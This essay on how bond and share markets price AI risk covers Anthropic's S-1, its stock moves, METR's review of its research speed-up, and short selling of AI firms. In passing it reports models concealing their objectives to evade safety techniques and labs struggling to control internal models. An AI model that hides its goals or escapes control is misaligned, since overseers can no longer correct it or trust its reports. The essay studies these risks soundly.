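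In a simple model like the formula, falling yields mean that releases made investors expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, which is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. The yearly probability must have started at least that high, so investors in November 2022 would have needed to see at least a one-in-four chance of an extreme outcome within ten years. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi also find the size of these estimates surprising.

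They also found some evidence that extinction risk can't be the whole explanation. If only the chance of money becoming worthless had changed, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity would have risen in price by the same proportion. At maturities of nine years and more, ordinary bonds rose more, though the difference is only marginally significant. Investors may also have come to expect lower inflation.

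### Other reasons for yields to fall

Several economists have proposed ways that good news about AI could lower yields without lowering anyone's expectations of growth. One explanation depends on who receives the gains. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. Those who rely on wages and safe bonds may get poorer, so they save more and accept a lower rate. Andrews and Farboodi describe a related theory in which AI makes the rich richer, and the rich save much of the gain because they already have most of what they want.

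Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster economic growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt, enough to lower ordinary yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. If they are right, this effect could easily explain a 0.1-point fall in yields around a release. But the price of insurance against a US government default should then also have fallen around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price.

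*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compares closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones. The rise fits the original argument, but it has at least two possible explanations. Investors may expect freely available models to spread growth more widely, or they may worry that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

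### Real yields in late 2026

Long-term real yields are now high by recent standards. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year real yield reached 3.02% on 20 August, a level that investors had not seen for 25 years, according to Kotok (*The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). Chinn (*Is It Real?*, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and late September came from higher real yields rather than higher expected inflation.

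The ten-year real yield of 2.91% is far below the 31% that explosive growth would imply, so investors are not counting on it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates. The yield is much less informative about extinction. With impatience of 1% and θ = 1, the formula leaves 1.91 points to divide between growth and extinction risk. If savers expect consumption to grow by 1.9% a year, almost nothing is left for extinction, but if they expect 1%, the remaining 0.9 points would imply roughly a 9% chance of extinction within ten years. Nobody can measure impatience or expected growth precisely enough to choose between these cases.

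Ordinary forces also affect yields. Developers' spending on data centres increases the demand for loans, which can push up real rates even if lenders expect nothing dramatic from AI. Kotok describes how the US Treasury has been buying back its own long-term bonds, which tends to lower yields. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). It is unlikely that savers' estimates of the yearly risk of extinction rose by 0.29 percentage points in those ten days.

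The nominal two-year yield was 4.86% in early December, only 0.21 percentage points below the ten-year yield. Fear of a catastrophe in the 2030s should raise the ten-year yield but not the two-year yield, so yields are probably high today mostly for a more immediate reason, such as the Federal Reserve's policy.

The argument also depends on people who fear a catastrophe acting on that fear. They can benefit by saving less and spending the money now, whereas a short seller can't collect her winnings after the world ends. But a person who sees a 1% chance of extinction each year still has about a 90% chance of needing her savings in ten years, so she has little reason to change her plans. People who are far more worried may be too few to affect interest rates. If 100,000 of them each sold $100,000 of government bonds, the total would be $10 billion, or 0.03% of the roughly $32 trillion of US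 debt that Kung and colleagues value.

Professional traders could have a much larger effect by shorting bonds on borrowed money. They would profit if other savers became afraid and yields rose while markets were still open. But a recession or a rush into safe assets could ruin them first.

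## Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November 2026, are almost entirely a bet on one developer, whereas bond yields can at most show how worried savers are about AI in general. In the weeks around the listing, from 26 October to 30 November, the company warned investors about risks to humanity's existence, an outside evaluator questioned how it had described its own progress, the press reported staff fears about unreleased models, and the company delayed training its next model.

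### What the filing told investors

A company that wants to list in the United States must file a Form S-1, which describes its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic's S-1 had 335 pages, 93 of which were risk disclosures, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). In SpaceX's earlier filing, risk disclosures took up 38 of more than 250 pages.

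The filing warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, weaponised it or gave it a lot of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted less familiar warnings. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a model that behaved in unintended ways could undermine that work. The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company says its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result".

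The filing treats these dangers as potential losses to Anthropic. Ortutay quotes several warnings that end with harm to "our business". The filing even lists an accident at a rival developer, because it could cause a public backlash and new regulation. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. But the risk of a catastrophe that ends markets gives investors no reason to avoid one developer's shares in particular.

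Shareholders also have little power over how the company handles the risk. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with those of other people it affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single special share. Investors who think the managers are too careless or too careful can do little except sell their shares.

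### Warnings that any developer could give

Brian Mulberry, an investment strategist whom Ortutay quotes, praised the rules that force companies to set out their risks clearly. But a warning helps investors tell safe companies from unsafe ones only if unsafe companies are more likely to give it. Safe companies also have good reason to warn, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. Suppose half of all AI companies are unsafe, and 99% of the unsafe ones and 95% of the safe ones would warn of a catastrophe. An investor who reads the warning should then raise their estimate of the chance that the company is unsafe from 50% to 51%.

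The length of the risk section is no better a guide to safety risk. Risk disclosures took up 28% of Anthropic's filing and at most 15% of SpaceX's, but a developer that studies its models closely will find more to warn about.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought the warnings were too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complained that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly in the filing, plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. He also read its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and noted the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic warns in its risk disclosures that this process could advance faster than its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Investors therefore learn that the main danger comes from the business plan itself, but that is probably true of every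 frontier developer.

The statement about models concealing their objectives is more informative because it describes something Anthropic has already observed, and a developer whose models didn't do this would have no reason to report it. But a developer that had never looked for concealment wouldn't report any either, and its filing would be more reassuring than Anthropic's.

### What an evaluator found

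The clearest example of a misleading safety statement came from a different document, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report assessed the dangers of the company's own models, including the possibility that AI would speed up AI research so much that safety work could not keep up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that Anthropic showed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

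The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

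The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the warning threshold.

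The public sentence may well have been true, but Anthropic left out the doubts that would have changed how readers understood it, much as Milgrom's salesman left out facts.

METR published the review on 5 November along with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They also saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

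These estimates are uncertain. METR's main analysis, which used a score combining many benchmarks, found that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

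Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the founder responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where the redactions mattered. Investors therefore get an outside assessment without much of its supporting evidence, though most developers provide even less.

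Meanwhile, Anthropic was amending its S-1:

| Date | Document | What it said about the speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Public risk report | Significant, but less than a factor of two |
| By 6 November | Amended S-1 | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About a factor of two in October |
| 10 November | Amended S-1 | Anthropic has met the threshold |

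METR's report may not have forced Anthropic to correct itself. On 3 November, two days before METR published, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) described new AI safety text in an amended filing. Anthropic may have known by then what METR would say, since it had the right to redact the assessment, or it may have reached the same view from its own data. On 10 November it said its conclusion that it had met the threshold was based on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

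An evaluator with inside access found the gap in the risk report, and a trader could not have found it from public documents. Anthropic was still private, so it had no share price to react. The company listed two weeks after METR's report, so the price investors paid already reflected any view they had of it.

Investors may even have liked the finding, because customers should get better products sooner if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast. Mowshowitz mentions that, before the listing, prediction market traders cut Anthropic's implied value by about 4% after it reported slower revenue growth. They might have raised it on news of faster research, regardless of the effect on the risk of a catastrophe.

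### The price record

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed 17% above the offer price, at about $97, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*.

| Date | Price | Kind of price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $111.50 | First trade |
| 19 November | About $97 | Close |
| 20 November | $83.05 | Lowest price of the day |
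| 23 November | About $87.60 | Close |
| 24 November | About $76 | Midday low |
| 27 November | $91.88 | Close |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Close |

On the second day, the shares fell to within five cents of the offer price, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut* (2026). This drop can be explained without a new safety failure. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) described a leadership crisis at Nvidia and investors' doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. When Anthropic was down about 10%, the chip designers AMD and Marvell were each down more than 8%. One portfolio manager thought investors saw nothing wrong with the company but were "skeptical of this market".

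Only a small part of Anthropic was available to trade. After the underwriters bought extra shares, the offering came to $93.5 billion, or about 1.1 billion shares at $83. That is roughly 8% of the company, though some employees could also sell from the first day. With so few shares in circulation, a fairly small group of buyers and sellers sets the price, and some of them don't consider safety at all. Index funds, for example, have to buy whatever is in the index. Reuters cites an estimate that they could buy up to 30% of the shares by the end of the year, presumably meaning those available to trade.

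### The day of the Axios report

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

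The same day, Anthropic's shares fell about 13% to a low near $76. This looks like a market pricing safety news. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) explained that such news might matter to investors because an unreleased model earns no revenue, and AI share prices are based on the expectation that new models will keep coming out on schedule.

The timing weakens this explanation. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) shows that the shares were already below $83 at 7:13 a.m. in New York, at least 5% below Monday's close. The social media post that 24/7 Wall St. cites for the Axios report went out at 8:41. Unless Axios published before 7:13, about two fifths of the fall came before its report.

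Plenty of other things could explain the fall. Sunil mentions rising interest rates and a wider sell-off in technology shares. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, points to a rival backed by Nvidia, and notes that CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing power, had fallen 8% that morning when Anthropic was down 9%. Their falls could mean that Anthropic's had little to do with the company itself, but the Axios report should have hurt them too if it made investors expect fewer new models.

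Some investors may have worried about the founders' share sales. A filing late on Monday showed that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had each sold more than 3.37 million shares for over $280 million. They sold to the underwriters at about $83 a share, the offer price, so the sales look like part of the offering and are weak evidence that the Amodeis knew of a hidden problem.

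*Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery", while three brokers stayed positive. *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) says the cause wasn't immediately clear. By the close on Friday 27 November, the shares had risen 21% from Tuesday's low, though nobody had shown that the employees' fears were unfounded.

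### A delay, and a 16% rise

On Monday 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It would also wait 14 days after training a model before using it to help develop the next.

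A careful investor had some reason to be surprised. In September, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz had read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone.

The shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is an intraday figure, like the 13% fall on 24 November, and event studies normally use closing prices. The shares closed up 15.86% at $106.45, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). This was the highest close since the listing, but below the first trade on 19 November. Anthropic's market value rose by $190 billion to $1.42 trillion.

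The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day. With no reliable estimate of Anthropic's beta yet, suppose that it is 1 and that alpha is zero:

abnormal return = 15.86% − 1 × 1.45% = 14.41%

If beta were 2, the abnormal return would still be 12.96%, so the guess about beta has little effect on the result. The choice of comparison group has a much larger effect, because several related shares rose sharply that day.

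| Comparison | Its rise | Anthropic's extra rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nasdaq index | 1.45% | 14.4 points |
| Philadelphia index of chipmakers | 2.74% | 13.1 points |
| Alphabet | 7.4% | 8.5 points |
| Average of four cybersecurity companies | 9.8% | 6.1 points |

The cybersecurity companies rose after Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Nolan says that rumours of a breakthrough had circulated all weekend, that Anthropic hadn't confirmed them and that some experts thought they were exaggerated. If traders believed the story, they had a reason to buy Anthropic's shares unrelated to the delay. Subtracting the cybersecurity companies' rise would then remove some of the effect of Anthropic's own good news, so the 6.1 points don't isolate the delay's effect either.

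The stock's short history also makes it hard to judge how unusual a 14% move is. The six earlier sessions give only five daily close-to-close returns. If those five had a standard deviation of 8%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 23%, assuming returns follow a bell curve. The move on 30 November would be very surprising at the low end of that range and unremarkable at the high end. Another estimate comes from option prices, which Inquisitr reports implied a volatility of 96% a year, or about 6% a day, on 24 November. By that measure, the abnormal return was 2.4 standard deviations, which would pass the usual test. Passing would show that something unusual happened that day, but not what it was.

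The shares opened 7% up and rose another 8% during the day, although the delay was already public. Traders may have needed time to digest a 4,000-word essay, but the later buying could also have come from the encryption story or from people chasing a rising price. 정 thinks bargain hunters also played a part, since the shares had been below the offer price the week before. Trading volume was 2.3 times that of the previous session, but that was the shortened session after Thanksgiving.

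### Safety, demand or noise

정 reports the view that the delay raised trust in Anthropic, so investors rewarded it for safety. The company sells mainly to businesses, and a reputation for care could win customers and make harsh regulation less likely. But a lower risk of disaster can't easily explain the size of the rise. In the earlier valuation example, with a gap of 4% between required return and growth and a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, permanently removing the hazard would raise the share price by only 12.5%. If the hazard started at 1%, investors would have to believe that a six-week delay had permanently cut it to less than 0.4%.

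Some of the people who follow Anthropic's safety work most closely weren't impressed with the company either. Nolan notes that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed.

Alternatively, investors may have taken the delay as a sign of strong demand. A company that postpones its next model may be confident that customers will keep buying its current ones. Delaying a training run could also free computing power to serve those customers. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss of $567 million, so spare capacity would be valuable. But Amodei gave safety as the reason for the delay and published no new sales figures with it, so investors would have had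 to infer any good news about demand.

The direct cost of the delay was probably small. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late and investors required a return of 10% a year, the shares would lose just over 1% of their value. Losing customers to a faster rival would cost more. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors might have worried less about rivals if they expected the whole industry to slow down, as he was urging. But they should then also have expected developers to buy fewer chips, and chipmakers' shares rose that day.

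Noise is hard to rule out as the explanation for the share price moves on 24 and 30 November, because opposite moves would have been just as easy to explain. The shares fell on 24 November, the day 24/7 Wall St. warned investors that models held back for safety reasons earn no revenue. They rose sharply on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed its next model. Even if safety news caused both moves, both could be rational, since the report suggested that the danger was greater than investors had thought and the postponement suggested that managers were dealing with it.

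A further delay in January would be a cleaner test if it were announced on a day with little other news. Investors who value caution might buy, while those who had assumed a six-week delay was harmless might sell. Even then, a longer delay would also reveal that the safety work was going worse than planned.

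## Short sellers

Anthropic's listing gave people who doubt its safety claims a way to profit from being right. Short sellers have long profited this way from companies that misstate their accounts, and economists have studied how well they do it.

Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, examined companies that misrepresented their finances. They measured abnormal short interest, the fraction of a company's shares that traders have shorted beyond what is expected for similar companies. Abnormal short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose most in severe cases. In a talk with the same title, Karpoff (2011) put the median time from the start of the misconduct to its revelation at 26 months. Going by those two figures, short sellers often became suspicious within the first year of the misconduct.

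Heavier short selling was also associated with faster discovery and with less inflated share prices before discovery. This doesn't prove that short sellers speed up discovery, because a clumsy fraud may attract both traders and investigators. An AI developer may also replace its models several times in 26 months, so a false claim about one of them could be out of date before anyone exposed it.

Other investors can't learn much from high short interest alone. Suppose 1% of companies are misstating their accounts, and short interest is high at 40% of those and at 10% of the rest. Only about 4% of the companies with high short interest would then be misstating their accounts.

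### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. According to Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010), 64 of the 216 cases came to light through the company's own governance. The other 152 came out in other ways:

| Who uncovered the fraud | Share of cases |
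| --- | --- |
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 15% |
| Analysts | 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firm | 3% |

These figures must be shares of the 152 cases, because they add up to about 100%, although Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010) presents them as shares of all 216. Short sellers therefore uncovered about 22 of the 216 frauds, or one in ten. That is still a lot for a small group of traders with no official powers, and about twice as many as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found. The number of frauds that went undetected is unknown.

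Employees did slightly better, but they often lost their jobs as a result. Of the employees named in reports, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Financial rewards may persuade more employees to speak up. An earlier version of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government led to more detection without more frivolous lawsuits.

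### How a short campaign works

Most short sellers say nothing in public, but an activist short seller researches a company, shorts its shares, publishes the findings and hopes that other investors sell. In May 2002, the hedge fund manager David Einhorn told an investment conference that he was shorting the lender Allied Capital because of its accounting. The shares fell by more than 10% the next day, and short interest had risen sixfold by the following month. The SEC later opened an investigation that covered many of the same criticisms.

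Short sellers' evidence is often in public documents. In October 2026, Keith Dalrymple of Dalrymple Finance published a report alleging that the listed company Csquare faced serious cash-flow strain. Csquare's filings showed $172 million of cash from operations in 2025 and $988.4 million from financing. A law firm began an investigation after the report, but this is not a finding of wrongdoing (AiSeek, *Csquare Shares Fell 11.8% After Short Report; Securities Investigation Followed*, 2026).

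Short sellers also interview customers and former staff, and some take the product apart. On 19 November 2026, Hunterbrook alleged that IEIT, a Chinese server maker on a US export blacklist, was still using firmware from the chip designer AMD. *AMD Shares Plunge 8%* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the evidence was in IEIT's server updates, which contained at least six firmware versions newer than those it used before the ban. AMD's shares closed down 7.72%. AMD rejected the claims, and Hunterbrook conceded that it couldn't prove an export violation.

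### What outsiders can test at an AI developer

A short seller could investigate some AI safety claims in a similar way, because anyone can buy access to a released model.

| Safety claim | What would show it to be false | Can a customer test it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Answers to such requests | Yes |
| The agent stays within its permissions | Records of what it did | Partly, in the customer's own systems |
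| The model passed its safety evaluations | Evaluation logs | Only by running similar tests on the released version |
| Test environments are sealed | Network settings and access logs | No |
| Thieves can't steal the model | A security audit | No |
| Safety staff get enough time and computing power | Internal budgets and schedules | No, though former staff may know |
| Unreleased models are under control | Internal incident reports | No |

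Product testing is cheap in the cases where it works. Suppose a developer says its model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, and the true rate is one in 1,000. A tester who sends 10,000 requests should see about ten dangerous answers instead of the one expected from the developer's figure, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. But the developer could fix the problem within days, so the share price might hardly move.

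More lasting problems, such as managers overruling their safety staff, leave few traces in the product. Even the victims of a failure may not notice it, as happened at two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered.

Former employees could fill some of these gaps, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from talking. US insider-trading law can also apply to a short seller who trades on secrets that an employee wrongly passed on. A fund can safely trade on a pattern it found by questioning a chatbot 10,000 times, but it might not be able to use a leaked evaluation log, even if the log is better evidence.

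### The cost of waiting

Even a short seller who is right about the danger can expect to lose money. Suppose a trader sees a 2% chance each year that a developer's safety claims collapse and its shares fall by 60%. Her expected gain is 2% × 60%, or 1.2% of the position a year. She pays 1% a year to borrow the shares. Shares also tend to rise in ordinary years, at the short seller's expense. If this upward drift is 5% a year more than the interest she earns on the cash from selling the shares, then

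expected profit = chance × fall − fee − drift = 1.2% − 1% − 5% = −4.8%

The short seller should expect to lose $4.8 million a year on a $100 million position. She would break even only if the chance of a collapse were 10% a year. Few funds could hold the position long enough to find out whether she was right, because clients tend to withdraw their money after losses.

She could remove part of the drift by buying an equal amount of a rival's shares. When good news about AI raises both share prices, her gain on the rival offsets some of her loss on the short position.

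| Position | Expected gain from a collapse | Fee | Drift | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year, no hedge | 1.2% | 1% | 5% | −4.8% |
| One year, rival offsets four fifths of the drift | 1.2% | 1% | 1% | −0.8% |
| One year, rival offsets all of the drift | 1.2% | 1% | 0% | +0.2% |
| One month, no hedge, collapse possible on a known date | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | +0.7% |

The hedge works only if the failure leaves the rival unharmed. If the failure frightens investors about every AI developer and the rival's shares fall by 30%, the trader gains only 30% from the collapse. Her expected gain is then 0.6% a year, less than the fee. Even if the rival is unharmed, her profit of 0.2% a year is tiny compared with the risk that the two companies' share prices diverge for reasons unrelated to safety.

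In the last row, the chance of a collapse is still 2%, but the trader knows when the truth will come out, so she pays the fee and bears the drift for only a month. An outside evaluator's report or Anthropic's January decision on whether to resume training could provide such a date. Activist short sellers create their own date by publishing a report. Some publish shortly before scheduled news, perhaps for this reason. Culper Research disclosed a short position in the chipmaker Cerebras on 28 October 2026, 15 days before the company was due to report its results (EconoTimes, *Culper Research Discloses Short Position in Cerebras Systems*, 2026).

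In practice, waiting can cost far more than in this example. The computing company CoreWeave listed in March 2025. AllMind AI's *CoreWeave shares surge amid short sellers' pain* reported that the shares had since risen 287%, leaving short sellers with $1.6 billion of losses on paper. The fee to borrow the shares exceeded 150% a year. At that rate, even a trader who correctly predicted a 60% fall would lose money if the fall took more than about five months.

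### Short reports on AI companies

The best-known short reports on AI companies since 2024 have mostly concerned accounts, export rules or the conduct of executives.

| Target | Short seller and date | Allegation | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro, a maker of AI servers | Hindenburg, August 2024 | Accounting irregularities and breaches of export rules | Accounting, legal |
| Tempus AI, a medical data company | Spruce Point, May 2025 | Aggressive accounting and overstated AI | Accounting, exaggerated capability |
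| Nvidia | Culper, May 2026 | Chief executive's ties to a suspected Chinese spy | Conduct |
| AMD | Hunterbrook, November 2026 | Firmware reaching a blacklisted company | Legal |

None of these reports alleges that an AI model is less safe than its developer says, and nobody seems to have published a short report on a frontier developer's safety claims. This is only weak evidence that short sellers can't investigate safety, because until mid-2026 every listed frontier developer was part of a much larger business. Reports alleging exaggerated capabilities come closest, because a short seller can test whether a product does what the company says. Regulators have also punished companies for such exaggerations.

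The accuracy of these reports is hard to judge. Culper's report looked prescient by November, when the issues it had raised had embroiled Nvidia's chief executive in scandal, according to CBS News' *Nvidia short-seller warned in May of CEO Jensen Huang's ties*. Super Micro's auditor resigned two months after Hindenburg's report, but in December 2024 a committee set up by the company's board said it had found no evidence of misconduct. The AMD report was only two weeks old in early December 2026.

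Most short sellers who bet against AI companies don't publish a report, and their reasons are usually financial. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, found in June that these bets were concentrated in AI cloud and software companies, and mentioned doubts about how quickly AI chips lose their value. S&P Global (2025) reported that short sellers increased their positions after a sell-off in Palantir, whose shares cost nearly 240 times its expected annual earnings. Average short interest in North American technology companies was 6.44% of shares at the end of January 2026, up from 4.99% a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Short interest in IT stocks reaches 13-month high in January* (2026). It is far higher for some small AI companies, such as BigBear.ai, at 29.6% of the shares available to trade, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *4 Heavily Shorted AI Stocks to Watch Right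 Now* (2026).

Famous pessimists give similar reasons. TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* reports that Michael Burry, who bet against mortgages before the 2008 crisis, hoped a crash would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from listing. He was concerned about the industry's economics. Steve Eisman, who also profited from that crisis, has become a prominent critic of the AI boom, but Celarier's *Why Wall Street’s Big, Bad Bears Aren’t Ready to Bet Against AI Yet* reports that such investors were holding back from betting against AI.

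### Bets against Anthropic

American brokers report short positions only twice a month, and the figures come out with a delay. The first official count since Anthropic's listing, for the end of November, was not due until the second week of December. *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reported that short interest was already rising.

Before Anthropic's listing, issuers had lined up ten funds that use derivatives to multiply the daily moves in its share price, half of them designed to profit from a fall. *The "Jensen Effect"* (FitzGerald, 2026) quotes Eric Balchunas, a Bloomberg fund analyst, who had "never seen" the short side of a single-company fund attract more interest than the long side. He wondered whether the cause was Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive, which had set off a rally in other technology shares the day before. Three days after the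 listing, *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (Leverage Shares by Themes, 2026) was promoting the inverse funds ANDD and ANSS alongside short selling and put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price.

Options traders were less one-sided. Inquisitr reported that almost 500,000 contracts had traded by noon on 24 November, with bets on both a further fall and a rebound.

Inverse funds are a poor way to wait for a safety failure. Their investors can't lose more than they put in, but the funds reset their exposure every day. If a share rises 10% one day and falls 10% the next, a fund that returns minus twice its daily move loses 20%, then gains 20%, and ends down 4%. If Anthropic's shares moved 6% a day, about what option prices implied in late November, and ended a month where they began, such a fund would lose about a fifth of its value. It would also have lost about 32% on 30 November,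 the day Anthropic announced its training delay.

The main reason commentators give for expecting a lower share price is supply. Lock-ups, agreements that stop employees and early investors from selling, expire in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes these figures from the prospectus:

| Date | Extra shares that holders may sell | Total, including the offering |
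| --- | --- | --- |
| First trading day | 315 million | 1.44 billion |
| 15 December | 303 million | 1.75 billion |
| 5 January | 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| 19 January | 353 million | 2.40 billion |
| 2 February | 353 million | 2.75 billion |

Another 1.7 billion shares become available for sale shortly after Anthropic reports its annual results. Holders may choose not to sell, and since the dates are public, the price may already reflect the lock-up expiries. But these expiries suit short sellers because they don't have to wait indefinitely. In 2025, EquiLend, which tracks share lending, found that traders had borrowed 83% of the Circle shares available for lending and were probably waiting for a lock-up to end.

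The new supply could also help traders who do care about safety, because more shares in circulation usually means more shares to borrow and lower borrowing fees. However, if Anthropic announces another training delay in January, the news could come close to a lock-up date, which would make it even harder to tell why the price moved.

*Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) lists the first earnings report and the company's governance as two more risks to the share price. A trader who shorts the shares because Anthropic can put its mission ahead of profit may be betting that the company will be too careful. Rising short interest could therefore even mean that investors expect more caution.

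### Manipulation and legal threats

Critics accuse short sellers of spreading false alarms. AMD's shares fell nearly 8% before anyone had proved a violation, and a short seller who bought back the shares that afternoon would have profited whether or not the report was right. Short sellers may also move prices without publishing anything. *The Long and Short of It* (Blocher, Engelberg and Reed, 2010) presents evidence that short sellers manipulate prices at the end of the year, when funds calculate their annual results.

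A false report about AI safety could be especially hard for outsiders to check. But the developer would have the evaluation logs and could publish them or show them to an independent evaluator. If it refused, investors might reasonably suspect that the report was true, although the developer might be protecting real secrets. Short sellers who publish regularly also have a reason to avoid false reports, because they need investors to believe the next one.

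A more serious problem for safety is that a short seller profits from a fall in the share price whether or not the developer fixes a flaw. Someone who finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack might build a short position before telling the developer, leaving users exposed in the meantime. Publishing the details could also help attackers.
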